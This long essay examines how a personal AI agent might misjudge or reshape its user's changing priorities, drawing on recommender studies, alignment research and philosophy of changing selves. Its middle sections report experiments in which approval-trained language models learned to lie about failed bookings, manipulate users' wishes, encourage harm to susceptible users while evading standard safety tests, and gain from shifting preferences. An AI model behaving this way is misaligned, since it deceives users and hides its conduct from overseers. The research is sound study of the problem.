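Some of these surprises had nothing to do with learning. One man was wasting energy because he had never changed a default setting. The follow-up is therefore better evidence of how supervision fades than of how often the thermostat was wrong about its owners. But these owners were unusually likely to keep checking, since most were technically skilled and keen on new devices. One who hadn't checked for about a year said he had "faith" in the Nest, partly because it lit up when he put his hand near it.

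The YouTube study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how long recommendations keep reflecting a user's old preferences, which studies rarely do. In a second experiment, automated accounts watched 30 videos from the history of someone who favoured far-right content, then switched to the history of someone who mostly watched moderate content. After about 30 more videos, the recommendations in the sidebar beside the video were indistinguishable from those for a moderate viewer. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. When accounts had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar adjusted just as fast.

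One product can therefore keep two models of the same person, one of which goes out of date sooner. The sidebar's quick recovery shows that a long history needn't make a system slow to adapt. But the conditions were favourable because the accounts watched moderate videos whatever YouTube recommended. A person who chose partly from an outdated homepage would give weaker evidence of a change in interests. Thirty videos may also represent weeks of viewing, since the team compressed several months of activity into two or three days. YouTube might have responded differently at normal speed.

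### Assistants that remember their users

There is much less evidence on AI assistants, and most of it concerns how the assistant changes rather than how the user does. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people, gave them to language models as context, and measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. Sycophancy generally increased, and it increased most when the models read a memory profile of the user. The models also reflected a person's political or other views more closely, but only when they could infer those views accurately.

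A similar effect in Mara's agent would make her less likely to hear an objection when she took on a third grant application. But Jain and colleagues didn't test whether the agreement changed what people thought or did next, so their study covers only the model's half of a feedback loop. Qiu and colleagues (2025) tried to study the users' half in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from people who have absorbed what the models said. In records of real conversations with GPT models, they found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out.

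That pattern fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or encourage different uses, and the study could not randomly assign people to versions. The study also looked at the diversity of conversations across many people, which could fall even if each person's priorities stayed the same, or stay steady even if those priorities changed a great deal.

The trials of Coco and Gumbo come closer to background agents, but neither had a comparison group that received no suggestions, so they can't show whether participants would have taken up the quiz questions or the podcast anyway.

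### Why short experiments can miss slow effects

Liu and colleagues emphasise that their results don't rule out effects from months or years of exposure. Their participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, which is long for this kind of research. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in one journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds.

A simple illustration shows what a single session can't reveal. Suppose each session shifts someone's opinion by a, and a fraction f of the accumulated shift remains when the next session begins. With regular sessions, the total approaches

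a / (1 − f)

An effect of 0.01 on the 0-to-1 opinion scale would have been too small for Liu and colleagues to detect reliably. If each session added that much and half of the accumulated effect lasted until the next session, the total would never exceed 0.02. If 95% lasted, the total would approach 0.2, several times larger than anything they found. Participants answered the final survey right after watching, so the experiments provide an estimate of the effect of one session (a) but not of the fraction that lasts until the next (f).

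Opinions on current issues may also shift within weeks while partisanship may take much longer, according to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers behind the X experiment works. An experiment can also begin too late to detect an algorithm's effect. If most of the effect occurs in the first few months, switching the algorithm off for long-standing users will show little, even if it has changed them a great deal. Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one during the 2020 US election.

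A null result is still not evidence of a slow effect, and longer studies don't show steady escalation. Panel studies cited by Hosseinmardi and colleagues followed real YouTube users for many months and found that consumption of radical content did not increase on average. In the MovieLens records, which also cover long periods, people who followed recommendations narrowed their choices less than those who didn't. These studies lack random assignment, so they can't isolate the recommender's effect, but a strong and general runaway loop should have been visible in them.

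### From media feeds to delegated work

Of the results from these experiments, the X result on policy priorities comes closest to measuring the kind of priorities that matter for a background agent. Participants ranked policy areas by importance, so moving one up meant moving another down, as in Mara's queue. But ranking immigration above health care in a survey has no practical consequences, while putting grants above hiring leaves a post empty. Colleagues will complain about that, and their complaints will reach Mara whatever her agent puts first. This should make her harder to influence than someone scrolling through a feed.

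Other differences suggest that an agent could have a larger effect than a feed. A feed recommends things to watch, but people still have to watch them. An agent that hands Mara a finished application has removed most of the work of applying, which may affect her choice more than a high position on a list would. She also has far fewer options than a Spotify listener, so if the agent neglects one of her duties, a large part of her job suffers. No study described here measured how strongly prepared work influences what people do, so the pull values used to illustrate retraining, such as 0.5 and 0.9, remain guesses. The effects found on podcast listening or political opinion can't replace them.

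The findings about misjudgment apply more readily to agents because they depend less on the type of content. A thermostat, a homepage and an agent all have to classify unusual behaviour as an exception or a lasting change, and all rely on people to notice their mistakes. Mistakes were easier to notice with the Nest, because its owners could feel within minutes that a room was too cold and could read the whole schedule on one screen. Mara might not learn for weeks that a good candidate had taken another job while the email sat below three messages about grants.

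## When does an agent gain by changing what its user wants?

Feedback loops and retraining can change a user's priorities even when the agent gains nothing from the change. In other cases the change improves the agent's score. If developers train an agent to earn its user's approval over several months, the agent can succeed by serving the user better or by making the user easier to please, and the approval score doesn't show which happened.

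*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a test that separates the two cases. Suppose Mara's agent could set her priorities directly, while everything else its work affects stayed the same. If this choice would affect its score, the agent has an instrumental control incentive over her priorities, meaning that it can score higher by changing them. Otherwise, any change the agent causes is a side effect. Side effects can be just as large, but an agent that gets better at planning will also get better at causing the changes it gains from.

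### A two-week example

Suppose that it is April and Mara now puts hiring first. Each week her agent can work on hiring, work on grants or do nothing, and she rates the week from 0 to 10. A week of finished grant applications changes what she wants, while the other options leave her priorities alone. These are invented ratings:

| Who is rating | Hiring work | Grant work | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
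| Mara in April | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Mara after a week of grant work | 2 | 10 | 5 |

If the agent works on hiring in both weeks, it scores 6 + 6 = 12. If it works on grants, she is annoyed in the first week but delighted in the second, and it scores 3 + 10 = 13. Training that rewards the two-week total therefore favours grant work. Hiring scores higher over a single week, 6 to 3, but grant work scores higher over ten weeks, 93 to 60.

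In this example, Mara's ratings are honest, and training strengthens whatever behaviour received the higher total. The agent does not need to deceive her or understand that it is changing her.

### A decision process with a changing reward

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of such cases. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a fixed reward function that scores each move. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a parameter θ for everything that affects how the person judges the agent, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The state of the world, s, and the parameter θ change together, with probability

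T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where a is the agent's action. The reward is R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person can score the same action differently at different times. In Mara's case θ is her order of priorities, and a week of grant work scores 3 before the change and 10 after it.

Treating θ as part of what the agent can alter makes its influence explicit, but doesn't settle what the agent should maximise. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no single plan is best by the standards of every θ that could arise. Mara's case is ambiguous. By her April standards, two weeks of hiring work beat two weeks of grant work by 12 to 6, but by her later standards they lose by 4 to 20. (Which of the two should count is the subject of the next section.)

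In one of the paper's examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, it gains from converting him once it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for processes in which a person can switch irreversibly from one version of themselves to another. If the long-run average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always have an incentive to cause the switch.

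Under their definition, an agent influences its user if θ follows a different course than it would have if the agent had done nothing. That inaction baseline is close to the idea of unaided priorities. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every best plan under it influences the user. This definition is broader than the test above because it includes side effects. If all useful hiring work changed what Mara wanted, the objective would count as creating an incentive even if the agent gained nothing from the change itself.

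### Eight objectives and their flaws

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose judgement an agent should maximise. The table applies each of them to Mara's two weeks.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What the agent does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Mara's in each week | Grants, 13 to 12 | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| Final reward | Mara's at the end | Grants, 20 to 12 | Ignores all her earlier objections |
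| Initial reward | Mara's at the start | Hiring, 12 to 6 | Locks in old priorities |
| Natural shifts reward | Mara's as it would have developed without the agent | Hiring, 12 to 6 | Gives no credit for helping her improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Mara's in each week, but the agent may not alter how her priorities develop | Hiring | May rule out almost everything useful |
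| Myopic reward | Mara's this week only | Hiring, 6 to 3 | Misses delayed costs and benefits |
| Privileged reward | One version of Mara, chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Mara that could arise | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Common training methods use objectives similar to the first two. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time use something like real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings of its finished replies is closer to final reward, since people judge a reply after it has had its effect on them.

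Initial reward looks safe in Mara's case only because the example starts in April. If it had started in January, the agent would have kept judging its work by her January priorities after she had moved on to hiring. Its outdated belief about her priorities would in effect have become its goal, and it might have gained by pushing her back towards grants.

Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is meant to respect. Carroll and colleagues adapted an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he rates every step at −10. Natural shifts reward fails in the same way here, because Derek would have kept the ambition without the assistant.

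ParetoUD, which the paper introduces, is the most cautious. It allows a plan only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction, and then looks for a plan that no other permitted plan improves on. Both versions of Mara give two weeks of inaction a 10. The later Mara gives hiring work only 4, and the April Mara gives grant work 6 and a week of each 9, so all three plans are ruled out. The later Mara's score stops the agent from helping with hiring, even though she would exist only if the agent did the grant work.

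These small examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often does. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume the agent already knows how its user's judgements change, which is what Mara's agent has most trouble finding out.

### Language models trained on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would find such strategies by themselves. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users who rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers then trained it on those ratings.

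In one setting, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Talking them out of it closely resembles Mara's case, because a user who no longer wants the ticket has no reason to complain. In other settings the model learned to encourage drug use and theft, to leave out the harms of something a user was considering, and to agree with extreme political views.

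In the drug use and theft setting, which imitated therapy, Williams and colleagues then limited the susceptible users, those who rewarded harmful encouragement, to 2% of the total. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. An agent that works for one person for months has far more information about them than these short descriptions gave.

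The team's safeguards only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model talked more users out of their trips instead. This is worse for drift, because users discover a false confirmation at the airport but may never find out why they changed their minds.

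The experiments are better evidence about flattery and deception than about changing what people want, which was central in only some of the settings. The simulated users were also built to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues reply that this matters less given the 2% result, since a few such users are enough to produce the behaviour. They got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer planning makes the problem worse.

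El and Zou (2025) extended these findings in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% with the other. Most of their other measures of harmful content rose. But in sales, one model's pitches became more misleading while winning almost no additional customers, so the gains didn't always come from dishonesty. Real people preferred the other model's pitches after training to its original ones in 56% of 925 comparisons.

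*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a person's view of reality or lead them to make judgements or take actions that don't reflect their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion. A model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes scored the riskier reply higher.

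This is the best evidence that approval from real users can reward undesirable influence. It doesn't show that such influence changed anyone's priorities, because the researchers saw only single conversations and mostly measured potential harm. People may also sincerely want to hand over some decisions. But approval at the time can be a poor guide to later judgement. Sharma and colleagues found that some people sent messages Claude had drafted and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

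Simulated users remain a weak substitute for people in this research. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. In conversations with real users, sycophancy from either the user or the model tended to increase it in the other. With simulated users, more sycophancy from the user predicted slightly less from the model. Experiments with simulated users can therefore show that an incentive exists and that a model can learn to act on it through training, but their estimates of its strength may not apply to a real user like Mara.

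### Planning only a short way ahead

An obvious remedy is to score the agent only on immediate results. In Mara's example, an agent that maximises this week's rating chooses hiring, because it ignores next week's delight about grants.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that it is hard to keep a learner this short-sighted. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that its own behaviour causes. An incentive to cause such a change is hidden if the learner does not act on it. In one of their tests, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A learner that maximises only its current score should always defect, so frequent cooperation is a sign that it is acting on the long-term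 incentive.

Ordinary learners passed the test. The team then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner was still training on immediate reward alone. Learners that had cooperated were receiving the resulting rewards when selection took place, so more of them survived. Q-learning, a different method, failed the test in three of five runs even without selection, because it usually repeated its last move and so learned to associate cooperation with high rewards.

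Developers could accidentally recreate this selection effect. Suppose a company trains each version of an agent on immediate approval, then keeps the version whose users are happiest after three months. Each version pursues only immediate approval, but the company's choice favours versions that made their users easier to please.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by constantly moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each one's investments benefited another. This reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels, except in some small populations, where it still reached 20%. But it didn't work in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed users' interests more. The additional change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%. Moving agents between users would also defeat the purpose of a personal agent,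 which is to know one person well.

Short planning horizons also have a more basic problem, because some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They conclude that shortening the horizon removes some incentives and creates others, and that developers have to weigh this for each use. A one-week horizon would suit Mara's agent poorly in any case, because filling a post takes months and much of the early work earns no approval until somebody accepts the job.

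### Penalising departures from a natural course

Developers can instead let the agent plan ahead but penalise it for changing the user's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated users whose preferences moved towards whatever they expected to see. Some preferences made users' choices more predictable, and predictable users were easier to keep engaged, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those preferences.

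The penalised recommender tries to maximise the sum of three scores for the same choices. The first uses the user's preferences at the time, the second their initial preferences, and the third the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. The researchers call the changes under the random recommender natural preference shifts. In the example, Mara's priorities would have stayed the same without the agent, so hiring scores 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 and grants score 13 + 6 + 6 = 25. Hiring scores higher however many weeks the agent plans for.

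The simulated recommenders' average scores over 1,000 user histories were:

| Preferences used to judge the choices | Short-sighted | Planning ahead | Planning ahead with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Planning ahead without a penalty raised engagement but led to choices that users would have found worthless, or worse, by their original preferences. The penalty reversed this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but it was 30%, and a company that earns money from engagement would hardly ignore that. The penalised system's high sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the system was trained to maximise that sum.

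These results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. The team also tried learning how users change from 7,500 past histories, which a recommender with many users could collect but an agent with only Mara could not. The learned model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the sum for an unpenalised recommender trained on it, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

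Defining the natural course is harder still. A random recommender is at least possible to simulate, though a random feed influences people too. For Mara's agent, the natural course could be, for example, no agent, an inbox in order of arrival, or an agent that drafts only on request. She might have been too busy for a second grant application with no agent, but have submitted two and come to enjoy applying if the agent drafted on request. The same behaviour could count as heavy influence or none, depending on the baseline. The comparison also becomes more speculative over time, since after six months her colleagues and commitments will have adapted to the agent too.

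Kanwal and Tran (2026) raise a deeper objection in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that people form their preferences partly through the tools they use and that a system which structures someone's choices is never neutral. If so, there may be no uninfluenced preferences to use as a baseline. Carroll and colleagues reply that a baseline can be useful for analysis even if it is hard to define, and that this difficulty is a reason for extra caution. That advice is sensible, but it doesn't give developers a number to put into the penalty.

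A well-defined baseline may not be a good one. If Mara would have drifted into answering whatever email came last, an agent that helped her plan her week would be penalized for the improvement. The 2022 study presents natural shifts as only one example of changes that developers might consider safe, and treats large departures from them as a reason to investigate. That works for an audit, where somebody can look into the reasons for a departure, but a training penalty applies to good and bad influence alike.

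### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving the agent free to affect its user while making sure that it gains nothing from doing so. Developers first mark part of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by manipulating it. A person's preferences are an example. The agent then maximises only those effects of its actions on the reward that don't pass through the delicate part. With Z for the delicate part, the agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

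U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed under some default action ā.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person would stay on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent detects this and takes the short path.

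This flexibility would suit Mara's agent. In April it would score grant work as though her priorities would stay the same, so hiring would score 12 and grant work 6. If she later chose to concentrate on grants for her own reasons, the agent could adjust to her new priorities. An agent using initial reward could not, because it would keep scoring work by her first set of priorities.

But the agent would also follow changes it had caused by accident. If each week's calculation starts from Mara's current priorities, a shift the agent caused last week becomes part of this week's starting point. Developers could avoid this by estimating how her priorities would have developed under a trusted default policy, but that brings back the problem of defining the natural course. The estimate is also hard to check. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify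 these path-specific effects without further assumptions. Researchers can calculate the effects in a simulation, but to do this for Mara, the agent would need a reliable simulation of her.

Removing the incentive also doesn't stop an agent from changing preferences as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, and it slowed the change in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Preferences still changed because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations had some effect, and accurate ones had more because they showed users the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it seldom do harm. They suggest that political beliefs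 may be fairly stable, since people encounter influences from many directions. Mara's priorities at work may be less stable, because a finished grant application makes grants more attractive to her, whatever the agent's reason for writing it.

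## When a user's priorities change, which ones should the agent serve?

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's present wishes should always override earlier ones, so it is not settled that an agent should follow a user's new priorities whenever it notices a change. Some economists also doubt that people's wishes change as often as their behaviour does.

In January, Mara resolves to finish a professional certification and asks her agent to keep two evenings a week free for studying. By April the evenings are still in her calendar, but she spends them reading novels or seeing friends. Her calendar could look the same whether she has changed her mind or still wants the certification but isn't doing the work. In the first case, the agent's belief that the certification matters to her is out of date. In the second, her priorities haven't changed, and an agent that revised its user model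 to fit her behaviour would introduce drift.

### Present desires and past ones

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compares two theories of what people have most reason to do. Under the Present-aim Theory, they have most reason to do whatever best fulfils their present desires or, in a stricter version, only those present desires that aren't irrational. Under the Self-interest Theory, they have most reason to do whatever is best for them over their whole life, with every period counting equally.

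If no period of a person's life counts for more than another, past desires should matter too. Parfit uses this to challenge the Self-interest Theory. He imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice and paying into a fund for it, then losing interest because of a new passion. Fifty years of strong desire might outweigh whatever he wants in the few years he has left, so he would have to keep paying for something he will never care about again. He also recalls that between the ages of 7 and 24 he most wanted to be a poet, and thinks few people would believe this gives him a strong reason to write poems now.

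How a desire ended also matters. Some desires count only if the person still has them when the time comes, such as wanting to swim when the moon rises if one still feels like it then. Others depend on a judgement about what is worthwhile, and people can reasonably ignore these once they reject the judgement, unless they regard their change of mind as a corruption. So if Mara wanted the certificate for a promotion and has since decided that the promotion isn't worth having, her agent can drop the goal. It is harder to know what the agent should do if her attention moved to hiring but she never decided that the certificate mattered less.

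Parfit's argument creates a problem for people who would count only present desires. If Mara can ignore what she wanted in January because she doesn't want it now, it is hard to explain why she must care about what she will want next year. Some philosophers reject the premise that past desires can be ignored. *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* defends the view that fulfilling a past desire now makes the earlier part of a person's life better, and Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, also doubts Parfit's case for ignoring desires that people no longer have.

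### Why people abandon resolutions they still believe in

Parfit also describes a pattern that could explain Mara's April without any change in what she values. People tend to care less about a reward the further away it is, and their concern drops most steeply over the near future. When both rewards are far off, they prefer a large late one to a small early one, but as the early one approaches, they switch to preferring it.

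Psychologists often model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward worth A after a delay of D months feels like

A / (1 + kD)

Suppose k is 1, passing the exam in September is worth 100 to Mara, and a free April is worth 40. In January the exam feels worth 100/9, or about 11, and the free April 40/4, or 10, so she resolves to study. In April the exam feels worth about 17 and the free month 40, so she doesn't study, even though the underlying values haven't changed. If she had discounted at a steady 10% a month, the exam would have been worth more by the same ratio in both months. George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has long studied this pattern, notes that scores of experiments have found it and that it gives people good reason to distrust their future selves.

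Even a theory that counts only present desires may not favour Mara's free evenings. People often regret this bias, and Parfit suggests that the stricter version of the Present-aim Theory could give less weight, or none, to desires a person wishes they didn't have.

Economists often describe temptation as a brief switch in preferences. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that people whose values had simply switched wouldn't feel torn, as tempted people do. He thinks tempted people keep their values but fail to act on them. He illustrates the difference with two dying people who ask for a priest after living as atheists. Bill, who has been committed to atheism all his life, asks out of terror. Brenda has a profound experience in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, converts, and is fatally injured on the way home. Pettigrew thinks Brenda's values have changed and Bill's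 haven't.

Signs that Mara feels conflicted could therefore help her agent decide which priorities to serve. If she keeps moving her study evenings to the following week but never deletes them, she may still want the certificate. This is weak evidence, though, because people can also feel guilty about giving up goals they no longer value.

### Stable tastes and changing costs

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose explaining widespread or lasting behaviour without assuming any change in tastes. They look instead for changes in prices, incomes and skills, including costs that nobody pays in money. Their main example is someone who listens to more good music the more they have heard. The usual explanation is that the person's taste for it has grown. For Stigler and Becker, the person has become a more skilled listener, so appreciating music has become cheaper.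 Its cost is

π = w/MP − A

where w is the value of an hour of the person's time, MP is how much appreciation an extra hour produces, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save later. Skill raises MP, so the cost falls and the person listens more.

The certification could have become more expensive for Mara in the same sense. Hiring has made her hours more valuable, which raises w, and she has forgotten the early modules after weeks away from the course, which lowers MP. She might still want the certificate as much as she did in January. If so, her agent should try to reduce the cost, for instance by finding shorter lessons or a later exam date, and expect her to return to studying when hiring is over.

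By the same reasoning, she may have applied for a third grant because the agent's drafts made applying easier, while her liking for fundraising stayed the same. If so, she would apply less once the agent stopped preparing drafts, though perhaps still more than she did before it started, because she would have become better at applying.

Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their hypothesis can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. So the hypothesis gives an agent a good reason to check Mara's circumstances first, but it isn't evidence that her values are stable, because almost any change of mind can be redescribed as a change in some hidden cost.

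### Weighing several selves

Suppose that Mara really has changed her mind. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. Following their later preferences doesn't help them choose, because whichever option they take, they will then prefer the other. Bykvist counts only how people would feel about each life while leading it. Mara should therefore compare how she would feel about her life with the certificate if she had it, and about her life without it if she didn't.

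This is sensible advice for someone choosing for herself, but a risky goal for an agent. An agent would do well by this standard if it helped turn Mara into someone who loved fundraising and then gave her plenty of it. A similar incentive favored grant work in the two-week example.

Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are their past, present and future selves, and the present self as making decisions for the group. The value of an option a is

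V(a) = Σ P(s) · Σ αᵢ · Uᵢ(a, s)

where P(s) is the probability the person now gives to each state of the world s, Uᵢ is how much self i values the option in that state, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights can also vary between states. If Mara is certain of the outcomes and only two selves count, she needs only these invented values and one weight:

| | Certification | Leisure |
|---|---|---|
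| January | 8 | 2 |
| April | 3 | 6 |

If January's weight is w and April's is 1 − w, then

- certification scores 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w
- leisure scores 2w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 4w

Certification ranks first only if w is more than one third. Serving only Mara's current priorities means setting w to 0. Serving only her original priorities, as one of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compared would do, means setting it to 1.

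Counting future selves can change the result. Suppose Mara's October self will value having finished at 7 if she finishes, and will value the leisure at 6 if she stops. When her January self has half the weight of her April self, the two options tie, so giving October any weight favours finishing. But Mara's choice determines which October self will exist, so an agent that influences her choice also influences the future values being weighed.

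The threshold of one third also depends on a point meaning the same in January as in April. Pettigrew discusses several ways of putting different selves on a common scale. One, the zero-one rule, sets each self's worst option at 0 and best at 1. The January self then gives certification 1 and leisure 0, the April self does the reverse, and the threshold rises to one half. With a January weight of 0.4, certification would win on the original scale but lose on this one.

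### Who sets the weight?

Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on the weights, and those he accepts are closer to moral requirements. He suggests giving more weight to selves with a stronger connection to the present one, through shared memories, shared values or sacrifices. Since the present self decides, Mara in April would choose how much weight her January self gets. The agent could not learn from any record of her behaviour what weight she ought to choose.

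A developer can also set the weight unintentionally, for example by choosing how fast old evidence loses weight only to keep old notes from piling up. Suppose an agent averages its evidence from January and April. If the weight of old evidence halves every two months, January's share after three months is about 26%, and the agent favors leisure. If the weight halves every four months, January's share is about 37%, and the agent favors certification.

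Pettigrew argues for a Beneficiary Principle, under which people are obliged to give a past self some weight when their present self has justly benefited from certain sacrifices the past self made. He doesn't count something as a sacrifice if the past self expected compensation, or would have received it if things had gone as intended. If Mara studied in January to become certified, she made an investment, and her April self owes nothing for it. Her January wishes would deserve some weight if she had instead studied to give her later self the choice, because that would be a sacrifice. Oddly, this means that the more determined Mara was in January to become certified, the weaker her January self's claim on her April self.

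Economists have used similar weights to predict what people will come to value. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people as choosing the worldviews by which they judge their experiences. In the version in Bernheim and colleagues' appendix, a person with current worldview α picks a new one, α′, to maximise

(1 − λ) · U(α′, z) + λ · U(α, z)

where z is what the person would do under α′, and λ is the weight on the current worldview. With Mara's numbers, keeping her April outlook and enjoying her leisure is worth 6. Returning to her January outlook and studying is worth 8(1 − λ) + 3λ, which is more than 6 if λ is below 0.4. A fairly flexible Mara would therefore talk herself back into wanting the certificate. In this theory the weight reflects a trait of the person, which an agent could in principle try to estimate, but the estimate would predict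 Mara's choice without showing whether it was good for her.

### Why later approval doesn't settle the question

An agent might push Mara to finish and hope that she will be grateful in October. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, are transformative, meaning that they change what people value in ways they can't fully appreciate beforehand. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein think this creates a problem for nudges, the small changes governments make to how they present choices. Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that one test of a nudge is whether the people it affects would judge it good for them. If the nudge leads to a transformative experience, they may approve only because it changed their values. Mara's certification is probably not transformative, but six months of doing mostly fundraising might be.

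Contentment with giving up a goal is just as hard to interpret. The social theorist Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Mara may have decided that the certificate was pointless because hiring left her no time for it. If the agent filled her evenings with grant drafts, she has adapted to limits it helped create. The agent might test this by freeing those evenings and seeing whether her interest returns.

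Elster's idea doesn't prove that Mara's January wishes were better for her. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. Mara might have been right in January to fear losing interest in the certificate, and she might also be right to enjoy her free evenings now.

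The philosopher Agnes Callard's work on aspiration suggests a reason for patience. She argues that people can rationally work towards valuing something they don't yet fully appreciate, as when someone goes to jazz concerts with only an inkling of why others love them. If Mara is trying to become someone who enjoys her field's technical side, boredom in the third month isn't a sign that she has given up. But an agent could explain away any amount of boredom this way, so it would need some evidence that the aspiration was hers. Pettigrew also warns against letting people's wishes about what to value overrule what they do value.

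### Binding a later self

Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Mara could tell her agent in January to protect her study evenings even if she later asks for them back. This differs from stating a goal because she has foreseen that she might change her mind and said what the agent should do if she does.

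People often accept such constraints indirectly. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium (2018)* argues that schools and firms help people overcome self-control problems by making them do things, but rarely advertise this. Mara could get the same help from a course with weekly deadlines. If an agent quietly made her evenings hard to book, it would also be imposing a hidden constraint, but one she hadn't chosen even indirectly.

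The Ulysses arrangement is easiest to defend when the later judgement is both poor and temporary. Pettigrew describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate a tenth of his pension to charity, irreversibly. He wants this now but expects to prefer giving the money to his children once he retires. Unlike Ulysses, whose judgement failed only while the song lasted, Fernando will hold his new values for years and may have good reasons for them.

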